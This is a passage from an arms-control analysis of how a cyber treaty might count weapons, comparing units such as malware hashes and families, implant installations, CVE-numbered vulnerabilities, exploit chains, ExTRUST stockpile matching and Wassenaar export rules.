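The opposing view at least leaves an object to count, and it may leave a record too. The U.S. Air Force must keep permanent files of all its reviews of weapons and cyber capabilities. These files resemble an early inventory but would be a poor basis for a limit, because the 2018 instruction keeps the earlier exception for access-only tools and minor modifications don't create a new entry.

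The entries would not be comparable with those for ordinary weapons either. One review can cover a type of bomb that an air force then buys by the thousand, whereas Biller and Schmitt note that many cyber tools fit a single target and need changes before reuse. Brown and Metcalf expect armed forces to write such tools for particular operations rather than hold them in reserve. If so, a list of reviewed tools would be a better record of past work than of a stockpile.

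Treaty drafters could ignore this dispute because they can write their own definition. The U.S. Air Force instruction's definition of "weapon," for example, excludes launch platforms such as aircraft and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), yet New START counted both heavy bombers and ICBMs. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines what it covers, as biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

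A cyber treaty could likewise cover any kind of software it lists, whether or not that software counts as a means of warfare for other purposes. Existing law would easily accommodate this. CCDCOE's *Scenario 10* notes that states may one day agree on specific limits for cyber capabilities, and a reviewer's first task is to check whether a specific rule applies.

The HBGary attack involved no item that a treaty could count, because the hackers relied on a web address, weak passwords and a known flaw. A treaty could instead prohibit an act, such as disabling a civilian water supply, whatever the attacker uses to do it. The law of war already prohibits some methods this way, including starving civilians and using human shields. Because these bans are complete, they don't require a unit for counting.

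## Counting malware and implants

A treaty that sets a number could start by counting malicious programs, the most literal unit. Even after the parties agree which programs qualify, they still have to decide when two programs count as one unit. Security firms have worked on a version of that question for decades because they need to recognise malware they have seen before.

### Exact files

Analysts usually identify a malware file by its cryptographic hash, a short string of letters and digits calculated from the file's entire contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows how to make two different files that share one. Two analysts in different countries can therefore compare hashes to check whether they hold the same file, without sending it to each other.

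A hash is much too strict to replace the identifiers that New START's parties put on their missiles. It changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, as *SIREN* (2025), a paper on recognising software on supercomputers, points out. Suppose an engineer adds one unused byte to the end of the implant in the water company example. The program runs exactly as before, but it has a new hash and counts as a new sample. If the engineer instead puts the unaltered file on 10,000 computers, all the copies share one hash, so they count as one sample.

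Malware authors make new samples because antivirus software can block any file whose hash it knows. They automate the work with packers, programs that compress or encrypt a piece of malware and attach a small routine that restores the original when the file runs. Packing one program with a thousand different encryption keys produces a thousand different samples.

This is largely why sample counts are so big. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports that the antivirus company detected half a million malicious files a day between November 2024 and October 2025. MalShare, a public repository, held 10,818,284 samples in September 2026, according to its *Platform Statistics*. MalwareBazaar, another repository, lists just over 1.1 million confirmed samples in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. None of these figures shows how many different programs the files contain.

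The parties could measure total size, as the Washington treaty did with tonnage, so that they wouldn't have to separate one file from another. Thomas Reinhold raises this idea as a question, "Counting bits and bytes?", in his slides for *Counting Cyber Weapons*, a 2019 conference paper. But size is a poor measure, because a packer can shrink a program without weakening it, and a few kilobytes of code can wipe a disk.

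### Families and their names

Analysts get closer to counting programs when they group samples into families. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines a family as a collection of malicious files that originate from the same source code, the text that programmers write and a computer translates into a working program. Analysts rarely have the source code, so they must infer a common origin from the finished files. Fully analyzing one unfamiliar sample takes ten hours on average, according to *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021), so researchers take most family labels from antivirus products.

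Antivirus products often label the same malicious file differently. Each company has its own naming conventions, and its software has to block a dangerous file even if it can't identify the file's family. One widespread family is called Andromeda, Gamarue or Wauchos, depending on the product. Some labels, such as McAfee's "Artemis", are only placeholders for files that the product can't classify more precisely. The 454 families in the *MOTIF* collection have 968 names between them, and WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017 and locked people's files for ransom, has 15.

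A majority vote among antivirus products does not reliably identify a file's malware family. In the MOTIF collection, whose labels come from experts' published analyses, the majority label was correct for only 62 percent of the files that had one. The *ClarAVy* software uses a more sophisticated method to combine the products' labels, but it was right for only 64 percent of the same collection and 57 percent of a second one. For nearly a fifth of the MOTIF files, no product gave the right name.

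Treaty parties could deal with duplicate names by publishing their own list, but they would have more trouble deciding where one malware family ends and another begins. Joyce and colleagues found the boundary between a renamed family and a new one "often nebulous". They counted malware as a new family when its developers had added significant functions and later reports used a different name, so their count depended partly on other analysts' naming choices.

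The count for Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins, depends on how a family is defined. Analysts treat seven offshoots built from its source code as separate families. ClarAVy wrongly labelled 168 files as Zeus, and 133 of them belonged to these offshoots. If a family includes everything that comes from the same source code, the software arguably labelled those 133 correctly. A negotiator could therefore defend counting Zeus and its offshoots as either one unit or eight.

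The public catalogues also give very different totals. ClarAVy found 52,371 family names when its developers ran it on nearly 40 million files. Malpedia, a catalogue that researchers curate by hand, had 3,603 families at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Recap of Community Malware Inventorization efforts* (2025). ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods and tools from the American non-profit MITRE, had 971 software entries in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

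The 971 entries cover different kinds of things. MITRE includes ordinary utilities that attackers have used, such as "at", a Windows command that schedules tasks. It lists AcidRain, which wipes modems and routers, separately from its variant AcidPour, but puts BlackEnergy 2 and BlackEnergy 3 under a single BlackEnergy entry. MITRE's data format has a field that records whether an entry represents a whole family or a single instance. These differences are fine in a reference work for defenders, who need a page for each thing they may have to look up, but they would matter a great deal if each entry counted toward a national quota.

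### One program on many machines

A family count also doesn't measure how widely a program has spread. One of MITRE's entries, Agent Smith, replaces apps on Android phones with versions that show fraudulent advertisements. It had infected around 25 million devices by July 2019, and a family count records all of those implants as one item.

In *Cyber Weapons as Components of Weapon Systems*, Baiardi and Sammartino distinguish a weapon from its *instances*, the copies of it running on different computers. They call cyber weapons "one-to-many" because a single weapon usually hits a set of targets in a coordinated way. When a weapon spreads by itself, each instance attacks neighbouring computers and leaves a new instance on every one it gets into. The developers can set a maximum number of instances in advance, but they usually don't if they lack good information about the targets or the routes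 to them.

Many of those computers only help the weapon reach its targets. In Baiardi and Sammartino's model, the weapon installs its modules for communicating and spreading on every computer it crosses, but adds the payload only where it recognises a target. They define a weapon's *power* as the number of targets on which it has installed the payload. They distinguish this from its *impact*, which depends mainly on what the targets do.

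An agreement on implants must specify whether it counts code, files or installations. Suppose two states have obtained the same source code for an implant. State A builds 40 slightly different files from it and installs each one on 125 foreign computers, for a total of 5,000 installations. State B uses a packer to generate 5,000 different files but has so far installed only 40 of them, each on one computer.

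| Counting rule | State A reports | State B reports |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with their own source code | 1 | 1 |
| Different files, identified by hash | 40 | 5,000 |
| Computers with the implant installed | 5,000 | 40 |

The two states look equal under the first rule. The second makes State B look 125 times better armed than State A, and the third reverses the ratio, although both states report honestly each time. Baiardi and Sammartino's measure of power would give another figure. If State A had put the payload on only 200 of its 5,000 computers and used the rest as stepping stones, its total would be 200.

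The number of installations probably comes closest to what a potential victim cares about, since State A can reach 5,000 computers today and State B can reach 40. But that number can change overnight. State B already has another 4,960 files and could install them all if it has found a way into enough computers. A state that wanted 4,960 more missiles would need years to produce them, and its rival would have a good chance of detecting the production by satellite.

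The owner may not know the total either. Baiardi and Sammartino explain that a developer can measure a weapon's current power if the copies report back. Some weapons have no module for reporting back, including many of those meant for computers cut off from the internet. A state that released one of these could only estimate how many copies were installed.

Checking the count is harder still, because the implants are on the other side's computers. Inspectors could count missiles at a base and leave them in place, but if a state disclosed where its implants were, the host could delete them. Declaring only their hashes would not help much, since the host could search its networks for matching files. The host could also count the implants it finds, but that count would miss the best-hidden ones, which matter most.

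Operators can also update an implant while it is in place, and Baiardi and Sammartino note that they can change its exploits and other modules as well as its payload. Emotet, which Reinhold and Reuter judged not to be a cyber weapon, appeared in 2014 as a program for attacking bank customers and later delivered other criminals' malware. Baiardi and Sammartino count three main variants and several minor ones, but treat it as a single, well-maintained weapon. This fits their argument that updates keep a weapon effective after defenders fix the flaws it relies on. An arms limit would need a rule for how much of a program its owner can replace before it counts as a new item, like SALT I's allowance for changes to a silo.

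### A similarity threshold as a counting rule

Software that scores the similarity of two files could supply such a rule. One common tool, ssdeep, cuts a file into chunks at points that depend on its contents, hashes each chunk, and joins the results into a "fuzzy hash". A small edit usually changes only the parts of the fuzzy hash that come from nearby chunks. The tool then counts the edits needed to turn one fuzzy hash into another and converts the result into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means the files are effectively identical.

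A treaty could count two files as one unit if their similarity score is at least 70. The number would be arbitrary, but so was the CFE treaty's minimum weight for a tank, and the rule would stop a one-byte edit from creating a new weapon. The parties would have to name the tool as well as the number, because TLSH, a rival to ssdeep, gives 0 for an exact match and larger numbers for less similar files, as *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) explains. Neither tool has a correct threshold, and *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026), which uses such scores to block known malware, leaves practitioners to choose one that suits their balance of accuracy and speed.

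A more serious problem is that similarity doesn't carry over from one pair of files to the next. Suppose files X and Y match with a score of 75, as do Y and Z, but X and Z score only 50 and don't match. If the rule joins any files linked by a chain of matches, all three are one unit. If every file in a unit must match every other, there are two units, and Y could belong to either. Perversely, the chain rule also lets a state that holds only X and Z reduce its total from two units to one by creating Y.

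Automatic grouping has had mixed results. Joyce and colleagues tested four hashes based mainly on a file's structure, using the MOTIF collection and grouping files whose hashes were identical. The strictest, peHash, almost never put different families together, with a precision of 99.8 percent. But its recall, which measures how well it keeps files from the same family together, was only 26 percent, and the highest recall of the four was 38 percent. A count based on these groups would be far higher than the number of families. Grouping files by a similarity threshold instead of an exact match should split fewer families, but it risks merging unrelated ones.

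That risk may be modest for files that nobody has tailored to the rule. Plohmann, in *Classification, Characterization, and Contextualization of Windows Malware*, found that families don't commonly share their own code unless someone has leaked it or the families are already related. But library code that other people wrote for general use makes up 15 to 20 percent of an average malware file. A state that wanted a lower total could add the same large block of harmless code to all its programs to push them past the threshold.

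Security researchers have mostly worried about criminals making one program look like many, which helps it get past antivirus software. *BCD* (2021) notes that a few well-chosen byte swaps can make ssdeep produce completely different results for files that are still largely alike. A state under a numerical limit would instead want many programs to look like one, so negotiators could infer little from good results against criminals about how well a threshold would work under a treaty.

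A similarity score also doesn't measure whether an edit changes what the program does, which is the weakness Brown and Metcalf found in counting changed lines.

### Splitting and merging to lower the total

How a state would cheat depends on the unit counted. Under a limit on families, it would merge its tools. MITRE, for example, gives the BlackEnergy toolkit and its plug-ins a single entry, and MOTIF likewise treats plug-ins as part of the family that uses them. A state with 20 programs could rewrite them as plug-ins for one program and report a single unit, with no loss of capability.

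Under a limit on programs that contain a destructive payload, the state would split its programs and keep the payload at home until shortly before an attack, as in the water company example. It could easily evade a limit on the number of different files by storing only the source code and a packer, then producing the files when needed. If the limit somehow also covered files in use, the state would have to put identical copies on many computers. That could help defenders, since they could use the hash of one discovered copy to identify the others.

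New START counts a missile by its first stage. The nearest equivalent for an implant would be to count the module that receives commands, because an operator needs it to control the implant and send it new parts. This rule would stop a state from lowering its total by separating the payload from the rest. But it would miss programs that someone carries in on a USB stick and runs at once, and intruders who work through the administrative tools already on the victim's computer.

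## Counting exploits and vulnerabilities

The owner of an implant can copy, split or rewrite it at will, but can't multiply the vulnerability used to install it, which remains in someone else's product until the maker repairs it. Vulnerabilities also come closer than any other candidate unit to having counting rules, because software makers, security firms and governments need to know whether they are talking about the same one.

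### One flaw or several

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program runs a public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability a number, such as CVE-2025-55182. It authorises software makers, researchers, national response teams and others to assign the numbers. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, they decide whether two flaws get separate numbers mainly by whether the flaws are "independently fixable", meaning that someone could fix one without fixing the other.

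Suppose the water company's gateway server mishandles both long usernames and long passwords. If an engineer can fix the username check without touching the password check, the server has two vulnerabilities. If both checks rely on the same faulty routine, repairing that routine fixes both, and the server has only one vulnerability.

| Situation | CVE numbers |
|---|---|
| Doubt about whether two flaws are independently fixable | One |
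| A flaw that occurs only when another one does | One for the pair |
| Several products that contain the same faulty code | One |
| Several products with the same mistake in separate code | One each |
| Doubt about whether the products share code | One each |
| Weakness that remains after an incomplete repair | Either a new number or the old one |

The two rules about doubt have opposite effects on the count. That does little harm in a catalogue, whose users mainly need a shared name for each problem, but a state under a numerical limit would have reason to encourage whichever doubt lowered its total. The rules also let assigners judge how many vulnerabilities a complicated case contains, and merge or split entries later. The maker of a product usually gets the first chance to decide. If a treaty adopted these rules, a software company could change a foreign government's total by splitting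 an entry in two.

The rules for what counts as a vulnerability are fairly clear. A weakness in a product must let someone harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, as in Lin's definition of a cyber weapon. General-purpose malicious code doesn't qualify, and flooding a website with traffic normally doesn't either, so a count of vulnerabilities would miss most uses of a traffic-flooding tool like Low Orbit Ion Cannon.

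The catalogue covers only flaws that are public or soon will be, which is a more serious gap for arms control. If nobody discloses a flaw, the assigner must reject its number. A state's secret stockpile therefore contains no numbered items, and the counting rules don't apply to a flaw until about the time it becomes public.

Even flaws that people want to fix can take a long time to appear in public records. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations an AI model for finding flaws in their software. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), Anthropic has reported more than 23,000 findings from the program, but only 126 have become published CVE entries. Some findings may be duplicates, so neither number is a reliable count of the flaws.

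### Tallies of zero-days

Google publishes the best-known annual count of zero-days. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They define a zero-day as a vulnerability that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available. This definition is slightly different from the usual one because it includes flaws that the maker knew about but had not yet fixed. The count leaves out zero-days that a state holds but has never used, or has used without anyone noticing.

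The totals change as investigators learn about old attacks. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reported a total of 97 for 2023, which Google later raised to 100. It also gave 2021 as the record year, with 106. The 2026 review calls 2023 the record and places the last five years between 60 and 100, so Google seems to have revised 2021 downward. These corrections are small for research purposes, but under a treaty limit of 98, the three late additions for 2023 would have turned compliance into a violation.

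Counts vary much more for the broader category of flaws newly known to be under attack, whether or not a patch exists. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck lists 495. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239 and compares them with 82 on the U.S. government's official list. Differences in the evidence each organisation collects and accepts probably explain more of the gaps than disagreement about where one flaw ends and another begins. A common numbering system helps organisations identify the same flaw, but it doesn't ensure that they observe the same attacks.

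National totals are even less reliable. Charrier and colleagues attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025. North Korea may have used fewer, or hidden them better. A tally of attacks can't show how many exploits the country still has.

### Many exploits for one flaw

Counting exploits gives a different total from counting vulnerabilities, because several people can write different programs that take advantage of the same vulnerability. Condon, Baines and Black (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the vulnerabilities numbered in 2025 in *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*.

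React2Shell is an extreme exception to the average of about 1.4. It is a flaw in React Server Components, software that many websites run, that lets an attacker take control of a web server with a single request. The software's maker disclosed it in early December 2025, and by the end of the month Condon and colleagues had found 236 valid public exploits for it, more than for any other vulnerability in history.

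Counting these exploits as 236 weapons would be odd, because a state with one working exploit can get into roughly the same servers as a state with all of them, and the same fix blocks them all. The flaw is the better unit here, since a defender can remove it.

Some flaws, however, are far more useful to attackers than others. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1 percent of the vulnerabilities numbered that year. A limit on known flaws would mostly cover ones that nobody has found worth using, and a state could give up hundreds of them without losing any real capability.

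### Several flaws for one intrusion

Well-protected devices create the opposite problem, because one flaw often isn't enough to get in. A phone's browser runs each web page in a *sandbox*, a restricted area that keeps the page's code away from the rest of the phone. An attacker may need one exploit to run code inside the browser, another to escape the sandbox, and a third to take over the core of the operating system. Security researchers call this sequence an *exploit chain*.

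Charrier and colleagues describe an exploit chain that attackers used against Android phones. It exploited a flaw in the Chrome browser, then one in software for a graphics chip, and finally one in the operating system's timers. The chain provides one way into a phone but counts as three vulnerabilities. Google's count of mobile zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because investigators found longer chains and recovered more of them whole. The count can therefore rise even if the number of ways into a phone doesn't.

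An exploit chain that Google collected in late 2025, which targets SonicWall's remote-access appliances, is harder to classify. Its first exploit gets past the login, its second runs commands on the appliance, and its third gives the attacker full control. SonicWall had already patched the first two flaws, one of them silently and without a CVE number. Only the third was a zero-day, and a remote attacker couldn't reach it without first gaining access to the appliance. The chain therefore involves three flaws, two CVE numbers and one zero-day.

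Other attacks need only one flaw. A single vulnerability in the software that Samsung phones use to read certain image files gave attackers access to all the pictures and videos in the phone's media library. A treaty that counted flaws would count the Android chain as three units and the Samsung exploit as one, although a spy might value either. Counting chains would treat the two as equal, but the parties would have to say when a set of exploits is complete.

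### ExTRUST and the comparison of secret stockpiles

Two states that wanted to compare secret flaws would need a way to recognise the same flaw without a CVE number and without showing it to each other. Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) designed a system for this in *ExTRUST*. They reason that a flaw known to two states gives neither an exclusive advantage and leaves both exposed. If each learned that the other also knew of the flaw, it might be willing to report it to the maker, which would be a kind of disarmament that doesn't depend on an agreed limit.

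Each state first describes every flaw with a three-field identifier: the class of weakness, from a standard dictionary; the affected platform, from another dictionary; and the name of the *function*, or section of the program, that contains the mistake. For the gateway server, the entry might specify a write past the end of a memory buffer, the gateway software and its version, and a function called "check_username". Reinhold and colleagues adapted this format from a public vulnerability database but left out free text because two experts would rarely choose the same words.

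A flaw that affects several platforms becomes several entries, whereas the CVE rules assign a single number when products share the faulty code. Separate entries are useful for finding matches, since a state that knows about a flaw on only one platform can still match a state that knows about it on ten. But they would distort a limit, because a flaw in a popular component could appear in hundreds of products and count hundreds of times.

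The identifier can fail in two ways. If the "check_username" function contains two separate overflows, both get the same identifier, so two states that each know a different one see a false match. If two states know the same flaw but one chooses a broader class of weakness than the other, the flaw gets two identifiers and the system misses the match. Adding more fields, such as the file that contains the function, reduces false matches but gives the states more chances to describe the same flaw differently.

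Reinhold and colleagues prefer missed matches to false ones, because a state that gave up a unique exploit after a false match would soon stop taking part. The preference might be different for a numerical limit. A state would gain from any identifier vague enough to cover two of its flaws, so the other side would want more detail. The rest of the system depends on whether experts working separately would write the same identifier for the same flaw. Nobody has tested this yet, and Reinhold and colleagues leave it for future work.

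#### The guessing attack

In the first design, each state hashed its identifiers and posted the hashes to a blockchain, a shared record that every participant copies and nobody can alter unnoticed. Equal hashes meant a match. A hash can't be reversed to recover the identifier, but a state could generate plausible identifiers, hash them, and look for the results in its own copy of the record. The other states wouldn't notice the search, and each successful guess would reveal one of their secrets.

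The danger depends on how many identifiers are possible, and the paper gives two very different figures. In their annex, Reinhold and colleagues multiply about 2¹⁹ platforms, 2⁹ weakness classes and 2⁵³ function names to get 2⁸¹ combinations, or roughly 2.4 septillion. When discussing the attack, they call the space "very small" and give its size as 28 bits, or about 268 million combinations. The smaller figure covers only platforms and weakness classes (2¹⁹ × 2⁹ = 2²⁸).

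An ordinary computer could try 268 million guesses in well under an hour, while a machine making a trillion guesses a second would need more than 76,000 years to try all 2⁸¹. But an attacker wouldn't have to try them all. The larger figure counts any combination of up to three English words as a possible function name, and anyone can read the real names in open-source software. If a product has 100,000 functions, pairing each with every weakness class gives only about 51 million guesses. The attack is therefore a serious threat to at least some entries even if the larger figure is right.

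#### Comparing without a shared record

The second design replaces the shared record with *multi-party computation*, a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. A run works as follows:

1. The states calculate the size of the largest stockpile among them. Each of the others adds random dummy entries until its list is equally long.
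2. Each state sorts its hashed identifiers and attaches two secret random keys to every entry, one meaning "no match" and the other "match".
3. The joint calculation merges the lists in order, which places identical identifiers next to each other, and compares the neighbours.
4. For each entry, the calculation selects the "match" key if another state has submitted the same identifier, and the "no match" key otherwise.
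5. It shuffles the selected keys and shows them to everyone. Only the state that created a key can recognise it.

A state therefore learns which of its own flaws someone else also holds, but not who holds them. The contents stay secret even if every other participant cheats. The drawback is that no state can run a check alone, which the first design allowed. A dishonest state could still enter guesses as though they were its own flaws, but it could no longer test millions of them in private.

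Reinhold and colleagues estimated the running time using five servers and a simulated long-distance connection. Five states with up to 500 entries each would need about 31 minutes. The estimates range from 2 minutes for two states with 100 entries to 492 minutes (just over eight hours) for fifteen states with 1,000. These figures are approximate because they timed a random calculation of the same size rather than the finished system. They are probably good enough to show feasibility, since governments could easily wait overnight for a result.

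ExTRUST finds matches but does not verify totals. Its dummy entries hide how many flaws each state has, revealing only the size of the longest list, and nothing forces a state to enter its best exploits. States also can't withdraw entries, so a flaw would stay on the list after the vendor had fixed it. A system for enforcing a ceiling would have to reveal much of what ExTRUST hides and have some way to detect omissions.

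### A stockpile counted by flaw, platform and chain

The size of an exploit collection can depend greatly on the unit used to count it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit for breaking into iPhones running iOS 13 to 17.2.1, versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. A customer of a surveillance company was using the kit in early 2025. The table gives its size in five units.

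| Unit | Total |
|---|---|
| Complete exploit chains | 5 |
| Flaws with a CVE number | 12 |
| Exploits | 23 |
| Exploits, counted once for each major iOS version they attack | 33 |
| Files that Google collected | A few hundred |

The count of flaws is a minimum, because Google listed no CVE number for 11 of the 23 exploits and its analysis was still under way. Five of the 11 bypass pointer authentication, a safeguard that makes it harder to hijack a running program. Under the CVE rules, a way past an imperfect safeguard normally isn't a vulnerability, so some of these may never get a number. Three of the five have variants of the name "seedbell" and attack successive versions of iOS, so they could be three exploits or one exploit with two updates.

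For the count by platform, the table follows ExTRUST's practice of making a separate entry for each platform, and it treats every major iOS version as a platform. An exploit that works on iOS 13, 14 and 15 therefore counts three times. The dictionary ExTRUST uses can also distinguish minor versions, and counting those separately would make the total much higher.

Counting chains comes closest to counting the separate ways into a phone, but a state could lower the total by storing the parts separately. A rule like New START's for missile stages would count only the exploits that attack the browser, which also gives a total of five. The same rule would fail for the SonicWall chain, because an attacker who already has a valid login session can skip the first exploit.

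The Coruna kit also spread to other groups. In the summer of 2025, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on fake financial websites. Google doesn't know how it passed between them. When a state sells a missile, its total falls by one, but Coruna's first owner could pass on a copy and keep the kit. If three holders each reported the same five chains, the total would be fifteen instead of five.

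Patches can also make these totals misleading, even if no one destroys an exploit. Coruna doesn't work on the latest version of iOS, so its owner has no usable chains against an updated iPhone but may still have one against a phone that hasn't been updated since 2023. A treaty would have to specify whether an exploit leaves the count when the software's maker issues a patch, when most users install it, or never.

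### What a ceiling on exploits would leave untouched

Suppose states nonetheless agreed to hold no more than 100 undisclosed exploits each. The limit would affect an important route into computers. Charrier and colleagues report that exploiting a vulnerability is the most common way attackers first gain access in the incidents investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

The ceiling wouldn't cover other ways of breaking in, such as stolen credentials and deceptive emails. If the team that attacked the water company had stolen an employee's remote-access password, it might not have needed its exploit.

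Known flaws are an even larger gap, because many organisations are slow to install patches. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, 116 were under attack by the day their CVE entries were published. For the other 379, the earliest evidence of exploitation came later, by more than a year in 148 cases. Some of those attacks may have begun before anyone noticed them, but late detection cannot explain the whole pattern. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) found that halfway through 2026, 46 percent of the flaws under active attack had CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier.

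Extending the ceiling to known flaws wouldn't work either. Anyone can download the 236 public exploits for React2Shell, so a state that had none could get them all within hours, and a limit on possessing them would mean little.

States could also use exploits that belong to someone else. In 2025, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since it began keeping track. A government could declare an empty stockpile and hire such a company for each operation, unless the treaty also counted suppliers' exploits.

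The ceiling also would not limit a state's ability to find new vulnerabilities. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which spies linked to China stole intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code that could help them discover more vulnerabilities. AI systems that write exploits on demand would make it even easier to refill a small stockpile. A state could stay below 100 indefinitely if it found a new exploit each time it used one up.

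## Counting assembled weapons and attack frameworks

An exploit gets an attacker into a computer, but doing damage there usually takes other parts. A treaty could therefore count complete weapons, much as New START counted missiles but not their guidance systems. Its drafters would first have to say which parts make a cyber weapon complete.

### The parts of a complete weapon

Lin names two parts of a cyber weapon, penetration and payload. Penetration consists of a route into a system, such as the internet or a person with physical access, and a vulnerability to exploit. Lin treats the choice of targets as a matter of command, not as part of the weapon.

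In *PrEP*, Herr proposed a framework based on the pieces of code that make up a weapon. It has three parts because it divides penetration into the propagation method and the exploits. Herr and Rosenzweig later applied the framework to American export law.

Exploits are separated from payloads because programmers write them differently. An exploit has to fit particular software on the target, while a payload has to produce a particular effect. An exploit for a popular browser can therefore go into many different weapons, but adapting a payload to a new purpose takes longer.

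Herr and Rosenzweig argue that a weapon needs a propagation method, an exploit and a payload because none of them does much alone. A botnet can send a million emails, but the attachments have to contain something harmful. An exploit opens the way for other code but does nothing malicious by itself, and a payload could almost never run on a target without an exploit. They compare the three parts to a gun's stock, barrel and ammunition.

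Requiring an exploit seems too strict. On a literal reading, if the team in the water company example had logged in with a stolen password and installed its pump-stopping component by hand, it would have used no weapon.

All three parts also appear in ordinary malware, so Herr and Rosenzweig distinguish weapons by what the payload can do. It must be able to delete or corrupt data, disrupt a critical service or break equipment. They exclude spying tools, reasoning that stealing computer files is no more the use of a weapon than stealing paper files. Lin includes spying tools but agrees that only the payload separates an attack from espionage.

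Herr and Rosenzweig call a destructive payload inherently military because it has almost no commercial use. A penetration tester can prove that a network is weak by getting in and creating a new user account, and the client gains nothing if the tester then breaks the client's pumps. Some destructive programs do have commercial uses, such as wiping a company's old computers before it sells them, and Herr and Rosenzweig would exempt these case by case.

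The payload is probably the least dual-use of the three parts, but a destructive payload isn't necessarily military. Ransomware such as WannaCry makes files unavailable, so it would count as a weapon under this test, even though mostly criminals use it. This seems to conflict with Herr and Rosenzweig's view that very few pieces of malware are cyber weapons.

Their proposal treats each part differently under American law:

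| Part | Proposed treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation method | Criminal law and seizure, without export controls | It is infrastructure, and sellers trade access to it |
| Exploit | The Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods | Testers and attackers use the same ones |
| Destructive payload | The U.S. Munitions List, which covers military goods | It has almost no commercial use |
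| All three together, with a destructive payload | The U.S. Munitions List | The combination is a weapon |

An exploit therefore moves from the commercial list to the military one when someone packages it with a destructive payload. An export official can apply this rule because the official sees the package a company wants to ship, but an arms inspector would have to know which files a state planned to combine.

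### Weapons kept in pieces

Suppose a state has three propagation methods, ten exploits and four destructive payloads, all stored separately, for a total of 17 parts. If every combination worked, it could build 120 different weapons (3 × 10 × 4), but many would fail in practice because, for example, an exploit for a phone is no use against a pump controller. A count of assembled weapons would be zero until the state combined the parts, so it could truthfully declare no weapons and assemble what it needed just before an attack.

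Lin points out that even if a defender recognises the means of penetration early, the payload may not be there yet. He compares cyber defences to nuclear ones, which are designed to stop the missiles and aircraft that could carry warheads, not the warheads themselves.

Negotiators have dealt with unassembled arms before. Some chemical shells keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until firing mixes them into a nerve agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals, munitions and equipment "together or separately", so it applies to the parts even before they are assembled. But the Convention bans chemical weapons entirely, so nobody has to work out how many weapons a stock of parts counts as.

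New START had to produce a number, so it used a first-stage rule for missiles and a one-warhead rule for bombers. An implant is more like a bomber than a missile, because implants and bombers are both carriers that the owner could arm later.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) controls exports of computers that exceed 70 "weighted teraflops" (roughly, trillions of calculations a second, adjusted for the type of processor). An exporter might try to avoid this limit by shipping circuit boards that each fall below it, for the customer to join together, so the list also covers unassembled boards specially designed to exceed the limit in combination. It exempts boards for a product whose largest version stays below the limit.

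None of these rules transfers easily to software. A treaty that followed the bomber rule would count every implant as armed, including the many that their owners use only for spying. The limit would then cover espionage again, and states won't reveal where their implants are. Arming an implant would also be harder to detect, because it only requires sending a file, whereas loading bombs onto an aircraft involves people and vehicles at an air base, which the other side has some chance of noticing.

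Applying the first-stage rule to cyber weapons would mean counting one essential part, most obviously the destructive payload. This would be harder than counting missile first stages, which are large objects made in known factories, because a payload can be kept as unfinished source code on any computer.

The circuit board rule would count parts specially designed for a weapon. It might catch a payload written for one model of pump controller, but it would miss most exploits, which are useful because they fit many weapons.

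### The toolkit as the unit

If assembled weapons exist only briefly, a treaty might instead count the attack frameworks that produce them. Developers maintain a framework for years and often give it a name and version numbers. A state could run hundreds of operations with one or two frameworks, so a limit on them would at least involve small numbers.

The main attempt to regulate frameworks comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Members adopt changes to their shared lists by consensus each December (U.S. government notice, Federal Register, 2015), and each then applies the lists through its own laws. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, stress how much discretion this leaves members, since none can veto another's sale.

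In 2013 the members added software for breaking into computers. According to Ruohonen and Kimppa, the members were responding largely to reports that repressive governments were using commercial surveillance tools, and human rights groups had lobbied for the change. The members aimed to stop certain sales rather than limit anyone's arsenal.

The 2013 text begins by defining "intrusion software". Software falls under the definition if it meets two conditions:

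- Someone specially designed or modified it to escape "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", such as sandboxes.
- It extracts data from a device, alters data on it, or changes "the standard execution path" of a program so that the program will run instructions from outside.

The text controls equipment and software built or adapted for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. A separate entry covers the "technology", meaning technical information, for developing intrusion software.

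Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* defended this arrangement. It explained that the controls are aimed at the software that creates, delivers and instructs malware, not at the malware that infects a device. Anderson's *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies* applied the distinction to FinFisher and Hacking Team, two suppliers of spyware to governments. Their products for operating the spyware were controlled items, but the programs installed on a target's device were not.

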